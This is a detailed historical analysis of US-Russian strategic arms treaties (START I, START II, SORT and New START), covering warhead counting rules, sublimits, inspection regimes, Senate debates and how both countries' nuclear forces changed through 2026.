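The last START I data exchange, in July 2009, allows a comparison of the counting rules on real forces. The START I figures below are official. The deployed figures come from Pifer. Russia had never published its number, so the Russian figure is the range he says most analysts accepted. The last column is the Union of Concerned Scientists' estimate, which uses 2010 data for Russia.

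| Warheads | START I, July 2009 | Actually deployed | By New START's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,916 | about 2,200 | about 1,762 |
| Russia | 3,897 | 2,600–2,700 (estimate) | about 1,741 |

By START I's count, Russia's force was a third smaller than the American one. By deployed warheads, Russia was probably ahead.

At least 976 of the 5,916 warheads counted for the United States were assigned to launchers that held no nuclear missiles. Fifty empty Peacekeeper silos still counted for eight warheads each. Four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles also still counted, because it had left their 96 launch tubes in place, and each tube counted for six or eight warheads. Most of the remaining gap between counted and deployed warheads came from partly loaded missiles, such as the Tridents, which carried about four warheads on average, half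 the number attributed to them.

Russia's gap had a different cause. *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Hans Kristensen's analysis for the Federation of American Scientists of the first New START data from 2011, concluded that Russia normally loaded its missiles to capacity. Its START I total was high mainly because it included launchers that Russia had stopped using but had not yet destroyed. The treaty counted 809 Russian delivery vehicles, while analyst Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009) counted 608, which could carry 2,683 warheads. The website's count still included at least two submarines under overhaul. Podvig estimated that 2,528 warheads were ready for use, and he thought even that was too high because it assumed that some bombers had a full set of cruise missiles.

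An attributed total could also rise without any change to the weapons. The American count rose by 340 in the six months after January 2009, when U.S. State Department data put it at 5,576. Podvig explained that the United States had declared its 50 empty Peacekeeper silos as Minuteman silos in January and as Peacekeeper silos again in July. If each silo counted for one warhead in January and eight in July, the change added 350 warheads, exactly the rise in the American total for ballistic missiles, from 4,514 to 4,864.

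The number 4,864 also appears by mistake in a table in the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report, as Russia's total under START I. The text of the same report gives 3,897, and official data support that figure. The State Department listed 3,909 Russian warheads in January 2009, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported that a Russian colonel gave the number as 3,906 to a military newspaper that summer. The difference of nine between 3,906 and 3,897 comes from a bomber, counted as eight warheads, that Russia had moved to test status, and a single-warhead missile that was apparently out of its silo on the reporting date.

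The table's own rows for Russia add up to only 4,138. Someone probably copied the American missile total into the wrong table. The rows also seem to be a year out of date, since *The "New START" Agreement*, by the former State Department official Christopher Ford (2010), gives the same 472 ICBMs and 79 bombers for Russia in 2008.

### What a sublimit adds to an inspector's work

Inspectors need a total to check an aggregate limit, but to check a sublimit they also need to know each weapon's type and whether its owner has secretly converted it to another type.

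START I therefore needed a long list of definitions. A missile became a "new type" if, for example, its length or launch weight changed by 10 percent, or its diameter by 5 percent. Pifer explains that this rule stopped a country from putting several warheads on a missile it had declared with one. To help apply the rule, each side had to let the other read nearly all its telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. New START has no such definition, so inspectors did not need telemetry to check its limits. The two sides still agreed to share data from up to five tests a year, and Pifer says the administration asked for this because some senators considered it important.

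Mobile ICBMs were the hardest to count, so START I had inspectors count them as they left the factory. American inspectors kept a permanent post at Votkinsk, the Russian plant that assembled the SS-25. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through one gate, where inspectors had scales and measuring equipment. The United States had the right to keep a similar post at Pavlograd, in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-24. Soviet inspectors could monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, that made part of the Peacekeeper.

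Besides the factory count, the two sides recorded the serial number of every mobile missile and notified each other when one moved between bases. Each side could keep at most 250 spare mobile missiles and 110 spare mobile launchers. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open at chosen bases for satellites to photograph. After an exercise that dispersed launchers, inspectors could visit to check that the right number had come back.

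These measures let the United States be fairly sure how many mobile missiles Russia had, but they were tedious. One American inspector at Votkinsk told a reporter that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

New START dropped the mobile sublimit, the caps on spare missiles and the monitoring post at Votkinsk. The Bush administration had agreed to give up the post before negotiations on the treaty began. Instead of the post, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that American satellites could follow it. The treaty extended serial numbers from mobile missiles to all missiles and bombers, and allowed mobile missiles only at declared sites.

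The sublimit was only part of the reason the earlier system took so much effort. Mobile missiles still counted toward New START's totals, so the United States still had to count them, but it could do so with less effort partly because it was less worried. Russia was building fewer than ten new missiles a year, while the Soviet Union had built dozens, and the United States had fifteen years of records on the force. Had Russia still been producing mobile missiles at the Soviet rate, the United States might well have insisted on keeping inspectors at the factory, with or without a sublimit.

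Dropping the categories also removed their definitions, which left a possible loophole. START I defined missile launchers on railway cars because it limited spares for them separately. New START defines a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled device", but a railway car needs a locomotive to pull it. Critics argued in the Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) that Russia could therefore deploy any number of missiles on trains without breaking the treaty.

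The Congressional Research Service disagreed, because another clause covers any device that launches an ICBM, including one on a train, and a joint commission could settle how to inspect it. Russia had also closed its last base for rail-mobile missiles in 2007, so the question stayed theoretical. Still, the critics had found a gap that was not in START I.

### Eighteen inspections a year

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. START I had allowed 28, but the two quotas were roughly equivalent because some New START visits combined two kinds of START I inspection. Ten of the 18 were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were at storage sites, repair plants and other places that held only non-deployed ones.

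At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it. Covers could hide the shape of the reentry vehicles but not their number. Because the hosts had to declare a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, a country that wanted to cheat had to lie about particular missiles and hope the inspectors picked others.

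Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a country had overloaded one missile in twenty and inspectors chose at random, they would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year and about a 92 percent chance in five years. Russia had around 445 deployed missiles in 2011, so one in twenty would be about 22 missiles, perhaps with a few dozen extra warheads in total. Inspectors would almost certainly detect cheating on half the force within a year.

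That fits the standard Pifer describes, under which inspections should reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. A few dozen hidden warheads would hardly be significant in his sense when each side had declared about 1,500.

The inspections could not confirm the total, which each government declared and updated every six months. They also gave no information about warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit, and inspectors visiting a bomber base would normally find bombers with no weapons on board. The system depended on both governments letting inspectors in, and Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty.

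The public learned less under New START than it had under START I. Kristensen complained that the first New START fact sheet held only six numbers, three for each country, while the START I releases had broken down each force in detail. The two governments still exchanged the details. But since each side could choose its own mix of forces, outsiders could no longer work out that mix from the published totals.

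### The size of the cuts

None of the three treaties required either country to destroy a warhead. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the two sides cut deployed warheads largely by moving them into storage. A "real" cut here means fewer warheads ready for use.

START I came closest to making its cuts hard to reverse, because it counted launchers until they were destroyed. But it counted bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could. If it had counted every weapon they could carry, the American total in July 2009 would have been more than 7,000 warheads, well above the treaty's limit of 6,000, instead of 5,916.

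SORT's limit of 2,200 warheads was nearly two thirds lower than START I's 6,000, and press reports in 2002 described it as a sharp reduction. The cut was about a third if the count included submarines under overhaul and the submarines and bombers assigned to conventional missions. The Congressional Research Service estimated that, with those included, the force the United States planned to keep would have come to nearly 4,000 warheads.

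The best-known dispute is about New START. The Obama administration said the treaty cut deployed warheads by 30 percent, a figure that compares SORT's ceiling of 2,200 with New START's 1,550. Pifer and the Arms Control Association used the same comparison.

Ford objected that SORT set a range, and that measured from its lower end of 1,700, New START's cut was only 8.8 percent. He also pointed out that the new bomber rule could allow an increase. The 60 American nuclear bombers could carry 1,136 weapons between them but would count as only 60. Even with one warhead on each of 786 missiles, the United States would have 1,922 warheads available, more than SORT's lower figure. Ford said this did not alarm him, but he objected to how officials and the press had described the treaty.

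The Heritage Foundation went further and called the 30 percent claim false. It cited a report by RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under New START. It also argued that New START's bomber rule was much looser than SORT's, which it said counted all the weapons at bomber bases. Only the United States counted that way. Russia counted no bomber weapons under SORT, so New START's rule of one warhead per bomber was slightly stricter than Russia's own practice.

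The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated the American force in 2009 at 2,202 warheads by SORT's counting method and about 1,762 by New START's. The new bomber rule therefore accounts for roughly 440 of the 652-warhead reduction from 2,202 to New START's limit of 1,550. Only about 212 warheads would have to come off missiles or bombers, a 12 percent cut from 1,762. By the same estimates, Russia would have to cut 11 percent.

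When the first official data came out in 2011, Russia turned out to be already under the limit, with 1,537 warheads, seven years before the deadline. The United States declared 1,800, so it had to cut 14 percent. Some of that cut required no change in its nuclear plans, since Kristensen estimated that about 84 of the 144 bombers counted had no nuclear mission and were included only because of equipment left on board. Kristensen had predicted something like this in July 2009, when the presidents announced their target range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. Kristensen (2009) wrote in *START Follow-On* that seven years was a long time for an agreement that "doesn't force either side to change very much".

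Kristensen put the number of weapons at American bomber bases in 2011 at 300 or fewer, about a quarter of what the aircraft could carry, so Ford's bomber scenario did not describe what the United States was doing. Adding those weapons to the missile warheads gave a force of about 1,950, compared with the official 1,800.

The critics were right that the 30 percent figure exaggerated the cut, because it came from comparing ceilings that used different counting rules. The 8.8 percent figure is no better, since it also mixes the two rules and starts from a level that neither country had reached. A fair estimate of the cut is 12 to 14 percent for the United States and, at first, little or nothing for Russia.

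The limit did matter to Russia later, though. In September 2014 Russia declared 1,643 warheads, one more than the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2015), so both countries still had to remove warheads before the limit took effect.

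## Why did the sublimits disappear after START I?

START II, the first treaty after START I, had stricter sublimits. On 17 June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to eliminate every ICBM with more than one warhead, and in January 1993 they signed START II to make this binding. A dispute about missile defence kept the treaty from entering into force. SORT, which the two countries signed in 2002, had no sublimits. By then the United States, which had originally asked for most of the sublimits, no longer thought they were worth negotiating.

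### START II

START II kept START I's limits in force, including those on mobile missiles and throw-weight, and added lower limits in two stages. The table draws on the *START II Treaty* (1993) and the comparison in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Joint Understanding on the Elimination of MIRVed ICBMs* (1992).

| Warhead limits | START I, by December 2001 | START II, first stage, by December 2001 | START II, final stage, by January 2003 |
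|---|---|---|---|
| All strategic warheads | 6,000 | 3,800–4,250 | 3,000–3,500 |
| – of which on SLBMs | no sublimit | 2,160 | 1,700–1,750 |
| – of which on ICBMs with several warheads | no sublimit | 1,200 | 0 |
| – of which on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 650 | 0 |

The cut from START I's ceiling of 6,000 to START II's final ceiling was larger than the difference between the two figures, because START II counted every nuclear weapon a bomber was equipped to carry.

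START II included a new sublimit on submarine warheads, the category in which the United States was furthest ahead. American negotiators had refused any separate ceiling on them throughout the 1980s, but now accepted one equal to half the final total. According to Federation of American Scientists figures, the treaty would have cut American submarine warheads by 70 percent, from 5,760 in September 1990 to 1,728, and ICBM warheads from 2,450 to 500.

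On paper, both countries had to restructure their forces, but the United States could do most of it by taking warheads off missiles it already had. START II made that easier by lifting START I's cap of 1,250 on warheads removed this way and its requirement to destroy the old warhead platforms. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report on SORT, the 1994 American plan was to keep 500 Minuteman ICBMs with one warhead each, 14 submarines with five warheads on each missile, and 97 bombers. The United States would have had to give up only its 50 Peacekeeper missiles and four submarines.

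START II would have required Russia to destroy its SS-18s or use them as space launchers. Some of its terms limited the cost to Russia. Russia could convert up to 90 SS-18 silos for smaller missiles instead of digging new ones. It could also keep 105 ICBMs of one existing type after removing five warheads from each, which fitted the six-warhead SS-19. If the two governments agreed on a programme of assistance within a year of the treaty's entry into force, both would complete their reductions by the end of 2000.

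These concessions did little about the main difficulty. START II banned the missiles Russia most depended on, and replacing their warheads would have taken a very large number of single-warhead missiles. The Congressional Research Service worked out a Russian force within the permitted range, with 805 ICBMs, 13 submarines and 78 bombers carrying 3,253 warheads in all. Of the ICBMs, 105 would have been SS-19s, so Russia would have needed 700 others with one warhead each.

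In July 2009 Russia had 241 of these missiles. It had planned to build up to 30 new ones a year but was managing fewer than ten. Reaching 700 would have taken about 15 years at 30 a year and about 46 years at ten, even if none of the older missiles had worn out in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts thought Russia could not afford such a force. The realistic alternative was to fall well below the American total.

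Without the ban, Russia's problem was much smaller. In the same report's illustration of a Russian force under SORT, 300 ICBMs carry three warheads each, for a total of 900, compared with the 805 warheads that Russian ICBMs would have carried under START II.

The American cuts would also have been easier to undo than Russia's. START II forbade either side to put warheads back on its missiles, but it was to last only as long as START I, which expired in 2009. After that, the United States could have returned 1,000 warheads to its Minutemen alone by going from one warhead on each to three, while Russia would have had no SS-18s left to reload.

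### The ABM Treaty and the end of START II

START II formally failed over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, not over MIRVs. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles.

The U.S. Senate approved START II in 1996. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, put off its vote for seven years while members criticised Yeltsin's foreign policy and parts of the treaty. It approved the treaty in 2000 on the condition that Russia would not complete ratification until the United States had approved several 1997 agreements about the ABM Treaty. These dealt with which successor states had inherited that treaty from the Soviet Union, and how to distinguish the defences it restricted from defences against shorter-range missiles. President Bill Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, in part because his administration feared the Senate would reject them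 and attack the ABM Treaty itself.

This also stopped the next round of cuts. In 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed on a framework for START III, with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. Formal negotiations never began, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on New START, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010).

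On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The treaty required six months' notice, which puts the withdrawal in June 2002, though the Congressional Research Service dates it to late 2002. Russia responded to the withdrawal by declaring that START II had lapsed. Officials on both sides had already given up on START II. General Yuriy Baluyevskiy, the second-ranking officer of the Russian General Staff, said in 2002 that it "should be considered dead". SORT, signed in May 2002, refers to START I as "the START Treaty", without a number to distinguish it from START II.

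Extra warheads are a cheap way to overwhelm a missile defence, so a government that expected the United States to build one had a reason to keep its MIRVs. Russia also had the economic reasons set out above, and the sources do not show how much each mattered. The ABM condition let the Duma approve START II while keeping Russia's MIRVs for as long as Washington refused to compromise on defences.

### Russian form, American content

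Bush did not want another treaty like START. A Pentagon review completed in November 2001 concluded that the United States needed between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, and on 13 November he announced that the country would reduce to that level whatever Russia did. He said the two countries did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions". He thought a handshake was enough but offered to put the commitment in writing.

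In Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings, published as *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell paraphrased what President Bush had told Vladimir Putin: "You can MIRV your missiles, you can keep more, you can go lower." Bush was telling Russia that it could build the kind of force that American negotiators had spent the 1980s trying to prevent.

Putin wanted a formal treaty with a limit of 1,500 warheads. When talks began in January 2002, the Russian side asked to keep most of START I's provisions, including its definitions, counting rules, procedures for destroying launchers, and inspections. It also wanted the treaty to require the destruction of warheads taken out of service and to state that American missile defences would not threaten Russia's deterrent.

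The American government was divided over whether to accept a legally binding limit on offensive weapons. Pentagon officials opposed one because they wanted to be able to raise or lower American forces as the world changed. Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, told a Senate committee in February that the administration had no wish to use a treaty to "dictate the size and composition" of Russian forces, and that it would be imprudent to "set in stone the level and type of U.S. nuclear capabilities". Powell favoured a binding agreement, mainly because it would help Putin against critics at home who thought he had given the Americans too much since the attacks of September 2001.

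Powell won the argument about the agreement's form. In March Bush agreed that there should be "a document that outlives both of us". That month Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to insist that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty. Biden recalled that Bush told him at a public ceremony soon after that he had got his treaty and now owed Bush.

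The Pentagon got nearly everything else it wanted. In mid-March the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, conceded that the two sides might store warheads for a time before destroying them. Russia then tried to use the counting rules to keep stored warheads from being redeployed. If each missile counted as carrying the most warheads it could hold, a country could reduce its total only by destroying missiles, which would leave it no missiles on which to put the stored warheads back. The Americans refused because they meant to keep the missiles, and in early May Russia gave way.

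Powell told the Senate that, contrary to press reports, the Russians had never proposed a regime for verifying the destruction of warheads. The Congressional Research Service says that Russia initially insisted that warheads be destroyed. Both may be right, since Russia could have demanded destruction without proposing a way to verify it.

American negotiators asked for the right to exceed SORT's limit temporarily and to withdraw on 45 days' notice. They dropped the first request because SORT had no interim limits to exceed, and they settled for three months' notice. START I had required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving, and SORT dropped the requirement to give a reason. The two sides could not agree on a title. The Americans reportedly objected to the word "arms" because it might imply that weapons had to be destroyed, so the Russian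 title refers to reducing "potentials".

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the content of SORT was American and its form was Russian. That is fair for the counting rules, the launchers and the stored warheads, but less so for the sublimits. It lists no sublimit among Russia's demands, and freedom to mix gave Moscow the single aggregate limit that *Pravda* had asked for in 1983. Some Russian commentators praised SORT for this freedom, which let Russia keep its old SS-18s and SS-19s or put several warheads on its new missiles.

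The United States gained less from this freedom. Its planned force under SORT had between 1,056 and 1,152 submarine warheads, well below the 1,750 that START II would have allowed. START II's MIRV ban would have constrained it somewhat, since the Air Force intended to leave two or three warheads on some Minuteman missiles. But the Pentagon most valued the ability to keep launchers and stored warheads, which it secured by rejecting START I's rules for counting and destroying weapons. A treaty that combined American counting rules with a ban on Russian MIRVs was conceivable, but Washington did not try for one, and Russia would probably have asked for a good deal in return.

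### Biden, Kerry and Powell

The Foreign Relations Committee began its hearings on 9 July 2002. Nobody opposed the treaty, but several senators disliked what it left out.

In his opening statement as chair, Biden said that ICBMs with several warheads were a cheap way for Russia to maintain a large force, but that an attacker could destroy all the warheads on one missile with only one or two of its own. He argued that Russia was therefore likely to keep such missiles ready to fire at short notice. John Kerry pointed out that START II would have eliminated the SS-18, and asked why the administration had left Russia free to keep it and even to build more.

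In his prepared statement, Powell wrote that sublimits belonged to "now outdated concepts of strategic stability", from a time when two hostile nations had to reduce each other's incentives to start a nuclear war. He wrote, "Now we have nothing to go to war about", so the administration no longer viewed "Russian deployment of MIRVed ICBMs as destabilizing". When Biden pressed him, Powell said it was fine if the Russians wanted to put all their warheads on land-based missiles with MIRVs. He told Kerry that he would advise against the SS-18 if he were the Russian chief of staff, but that the choice was Russia's.

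Ten years earlier, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Powell had recommended START I to the Senate because it cut these same missiles. His explanation for the change was political. He told the committee that when he commanded an American corps in Germany, he faced a Soviet army across the border and expected to ask for nuclear weapons within a week of a Soviet attack. That confrontation had since ended. When the United States raised the alert level of its strategic forces in September 2001, Putin did not respond in kind and instead suspended parts of a Russian nuclear exercise.

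This is a good answer to anyone who feared a deliberate Russian attack, but a weaker one to Biden, who was worried about nervous Russian commanders. A government that does not want war can still misread a radar screen, and if its missiles cannot survive an attack, it has less time to check. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service made the same point about false or ambiguous warnings. Powell also argued that low numbers made sublimits unnecessary, but they did not change the ratio that worried Biden, because two American warheads could still threaten the ten on an SS-18.

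Kerry asked why the United States needed 1,700 warheads and thousands more in reserve if Russia was now a friend. He also asked why, if the reserve was a hedge against Russia turning hostile, the treaty had no inspections and no requirement to destroy anything. Powell replied that other countries had nuclear weapons, that more might acquire them, and that nobody could forecast the next ten years. He made the same argument for freedom to mix in his prepared statement, saying that the United States had to be free to choose the structure of its forces because it could not predict its future enemies.

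So the administration expected friendly relations with Russia when it dropped the limits on Russian forces, but it kept its own options open in case of surprises. This is consistent only if Russia was unlikely to be the source of a surprise.

Kerry exaggerated one danger, since START I's sublimits still bound Russia and kept it from adding SS-18s before December 2009.

The Senate approved SORT by 95 votes to 0 on 6 March 2003, and required annual reports on both countries' progress to make up for the treaty's lack of a timetable. The Duma delayed its vote in protest at the American invasion of Iraq, then approved the treaty on 14 May.

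### Borrowed inspections

SORT also depended on START I for information. It had no data exchange or inspections of its own, and Powell reported to Congress that the treaty "is not constructed to be verifiable" within the meaning of US arms control law. The administration argued that the United States and Russia, as partners, no longer needed verification, and that START I's inspections would still show what Russia had.

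START I was due to expire in December 2009, three years before SORT's limit took effect. Senator Richard Lugar asked about the gap at the first hearing. Powell said there were about seven years to find an answer, and the two countries could always extend START I's provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, told the committee that there was "plenty of time to sort through what we will do thereafter".

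SORT set up a commission that was supposed to meet twice a year, but it rarely met because the treaty had so few rules that there was little to discuss. A separate working group on transparency disbanded. In 2005, the State Department told Congress that START I provided "important data" for monitoring SORT. In 2006, just as the United States and Russia started to discuss what should follow START I, it downgraded this to "additional data".

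Russia and the Bush administration held the same positions as in 2002. Russia wanted a binding successor with much of START I's detail. The Bush administration thought that few of START I's measures were still necessary and proposed voluntary data exchanges and visits. They talked through 2007 and 2008 without agreeing. In November 2008 they met with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other parties to START I, but could not agree to extend the treaty either.

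Russia had complained for a decade about START I's sublimits, but it kept trying to preserve much of the rest of the treaty. It wanted to know what forces the Americans had and to have them destroy launchers, and neither aim required a limit on any particular kind of missile.

### What New START restored

President Barack Obama took office in January 2009, and START I was due to expire that December. In April he and President Dmitry Medvedev instructed their negotiators to write a new treaty with limits below SORT's and verification measures that drew on experience with START I. Their instructions left out missile defence, shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage.

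In Moscow that July the two presidents signed a Joint Understanding that set ranges for the final numbers.

| | Joint Understanding, July 2009 | New START, April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,500–1,675 | 1,550 |
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 500–1,100 | 700 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | none | 800 |

The ranges suggest that the two sides disagreed mainly about delivery vehicles. They were within 175 of each other on warheads, but the upper figure for delivery vehicles was more than twice the lower one. Since the United States had more delivery vehicles and loaded fewer warheads on each than it could carry, a low ceiling on vehicles would have addressed Russia's 2002 complaint that the Americans could quickly reload. The final limit on delivery vehicles was nearer the low end.

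START I expired on 5 December 2009, before talks on its successor had finished. The presidents promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the old treaty until the new one was ready, and signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. Like START I but unlike SORT, New START had agreed definitions, a counting rule, a shared database, notifications and inspections. It left out START I's ceilings on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight, and some of its restrictions on military exercises and on moving mobile launchers out of their bases.

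The Congressional Research Service's 2022 report on the treaty gives two general reasons for leaving out the sublimits. Both governments were less concerned with Cold War models of stability, and the United States wanted to decide the structure of its own forces. The report adds that the negotiators cared much more about keeping up cooperation than about closing every route to cheating.

Russia had a specific demand about only one category, mobile missiles. It pressed for looser rules because START I's restrictions affected only Russian forces, and it argued that mobile missiles made the balance more stable because they were hard to destroy. American officials agreed, although many had wanted to ban the same missiles in the 1980s because the United States could not target them.

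They had also stopped believing in one danger that the START I limits addressed, that crews would fire their missiles and then reload the launchers with hidden spares. Russia would have had to send spare missiles and loading equipment into the field with its launchers and reload them in the middle of a nuclear war. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia had never practised this.

The mobile and heavy sublimits therefore disappeared for opposite reasons. By 2010 both governments thought that mobile missiles improved stability, so removing their ceiling followed the reasoning Schelling and Halperin set out in 1961. Nobody had produced a comparable argument for the heavy SS-18, which remained as tempting a target as ever. Its ceiling disappeared because the United States no longer considered the danger serious enough to make concessions to limit it.

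New START dropped START I's ceilings on particular missiles but kept the older preference for slow weapons by giving countries an incentive to add bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carried, so a country could have more than 1,550 weapons by adding bombers, within the ceiling on delivery vehicles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report explains this rule partly by the reasoning behind START I's discount for bomber weapons.

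### The Senate in 2010

By the time New START reached the Senate, Powell's claim that the two countries had nothing to go to war about was harder to defend. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in August 2008, and NATO had suspended high-level contacts for the rest of that year. The committee's majority acknowledged in its report that the two countries, though no longer enemies, still disagreed about NATO, Georgia and Russian troops in other countries, and that each kept thousands of weapons able to destroy the other. The majority concluded that measures to keep the nuclear balance stable were still prudent.

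The measures it meant were totals, data and inspections. It listed the absence of sublimits among the treaty's advantages, because the United States could arrange its forces as it liked and could add warheads to its missiles and bombers if a warhead design failed or relations with Russia collapsed. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the committee that the limits left him a "sufficiently robust and flexible deterrent force". His main argument for the treaty was that without it the United States would have to guess at Russian forces, and would then build too little or too much.

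Kerry, who had asked Powell about the SS-18s in 2002, was now chairman and presented the report. Biden was Vice President in the administration that had negotiated New START. Both men had complained about Russia's freedom to keep MIRVs, and both now supported a treaty that preserved it. They may not have changed their minds about MIRVs. Kerry had also called the lack of verification the most gaping hole in SORT, and New START addressed much of that problem with data exchanges and 18 inspections a year.

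In a dissent, five Republican senators, James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe, called the limits "porous". They predicted that Russia could easily have well over 2,000 real warheads by the end of the treaty's ten years, because of the bomber rule and because sea-launched cruise missiles did not count. They objected that only the United States would have to eliminate delivery vehicles, since Russia had already fallen below the ceiling as its old missiles wore out. They called New START "a bad deal coming and going" because it required no real Russian cuts now and would not effectively limit a Russian build-up later.

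The dissenters also considered countries other than Russia. They imagined a China with 500 to 1,000 warheads, India and Pakistan with about 150 each, and Iran and North Korea with about 50 each, and asked whether 1,550 American warheads would be enough to deter them all and reassure more than thirty allies. They objected that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military balances, had not examined the treaty's numbers. They particularly disliked the rule that conventional warheads on ballistic missiles count towards the limits, because it restricted American options for striking quickly without nuclear weapons.

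These are partly arguments for more American flexibility. The dissenters wanted tighter limits on Russia and looser ones on the United States, as many American officials had in the 1980s. START II's ban on MIRVs would have met their complaint about Russian cuts better than anything in New START. Russia would have had to give up its SS-18s and reduce its SS-19s to one warhead each. In July 2009 those missiles carried 1,760 warheads at START I's attributed loadings. Russia would presumably have wanted limits on American submarines or missile defences in exchange, and the dissenters regarded even New START's few words about missile defence as too great a concession.

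The mix of strategic forces had held up negotiators through much of the 1980s, but it hardly came up in the debate over the treaty. Senator John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, sent six criticisms of his own, about missile defence, spending on American nuclear weapons, the powers of the treaty's joint commission, Russian tactical weapons, conventional missiles, and the reporting of Russian compliance and test data. None concerned the mix of Russia's strategic forces. Carl Levin, the committee's Democratic chairman, supported the treaty and did not raise the mix either.

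On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26.

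## What did Russia and the United States do with the freedom?

START I's ceilings on heavy and mobile missiles lapsed with the treaty in December 2009. Over the next sixteen years, Russia moved most of its land-based warheads from silos to truck-mounted missiles and struggled to build a new heavy missile. The United States cut its silo-based missiles to one warhead each, kept most of its warheads at sea, and left considerable room on its missiles in case a later president wanted to add warheads.

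### Where the warheads are

| Warheads | Russia, July 2009 | Russia, March 2026 | United States, 2009 | United States, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs in silos | 1,810 | 334 | 550 | 400 |
| On mobile ICBMs | 191 | 558 | 0 | 0 |
| On submarines | 1,288 | 704 | 1,152 | 970 |
| For bombers | 608 | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 3,897 | 1,796 | 2,202 | 1,670 |

The Russian figures for 2009 are START I counts, which overstated the deployed force. The American figures for 2009 come from dividing up the Union of Concerned Scientists' estimate of 2,202 warheads, assuming four on each of 288 Trident missiles and 500 weapons for bombers.

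The 2026 figures are estimates by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) draws on satellite images, official statements and old treaty data. The split between silos and trucks follows from their table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,370 strategic warheads on missiles, 400 of them on Minutemen. The 2026 bomber figures count weapons stored at the bases.

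By these counts, silos held 46 percent of Russia's warheads in 2009 and hold 19 percent now, while the share on mobile missiles rose from 5 percent to 31 percent. The American force changed less, and its share of warheads on submarines rose from just over half to 58 percent.

When New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018, the United States declared 1,350 warheads on 652 missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,444 on 527, according to the State Department. Each Minuteman and each bomber counted as one warhead, so roughly 900 of the American warheads were on submarines. Neither government published a breakdown of the Russian total.

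Russia last reported its figures in September 2022, when it had 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The United States then had 1,420, with 981 on Tridents, 396 on Minutemen and 43 counted for bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit during parts of 2024, but was confident that it had not exceeded it on a large scale.

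### Three warheads on a truck

The RS-24, or Yars, accounts for most of the change on the Russian side. It is an ICBM that carries up to three warheads. Russia first deployed it in 2010, and by March 2026 had 180 on trucks and 24 in silos. At three warheads each, they carry 612, more than two thirds of the warheads on Russian ICBMs.

START I's rules on missile types had stood in the way of putting several warheads on the RS-24. The RS-24 is a modified Topol-M, which START I counted as carrying one warhead, and the treaty forbade a country to test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to it. Russia could get round this only by changing the missile enough to make it a "new type". The treaty's ceiling on mobile missile warheads was not the obstacle, since it was about twice the number those missiles carry today.

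NATO classifies the two missiles as variants of the SS-27, calling the Topol-M Mod 1 and the RS-24 Mod 2. Russia described the RS-24 as a new missile and began flight-testing it in 2007. It deployed none until START I had expired, so the two governments never had to settle whether the RS-24 was a new type. START II would have banned it either way.

Russia's choice made economic sense. It has deployed about 13 of these missiles a year since 2010, so deploying 612 warheads on missiles with one each would have taken about 47 years. Russian leaders have also long feared that American missile defences could weaken their retaliation, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

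Russia is now also replacing its single-warhead Topol-Ms with Yars missiles. It finished deploying 78 Topol-Ms in 2012, 60 in silos and 18 on trucks. Kristensen and colleagues write that the change could add several hundred warheads, but at their figure of three warheads per Yars, replacing all 78 would add 156.

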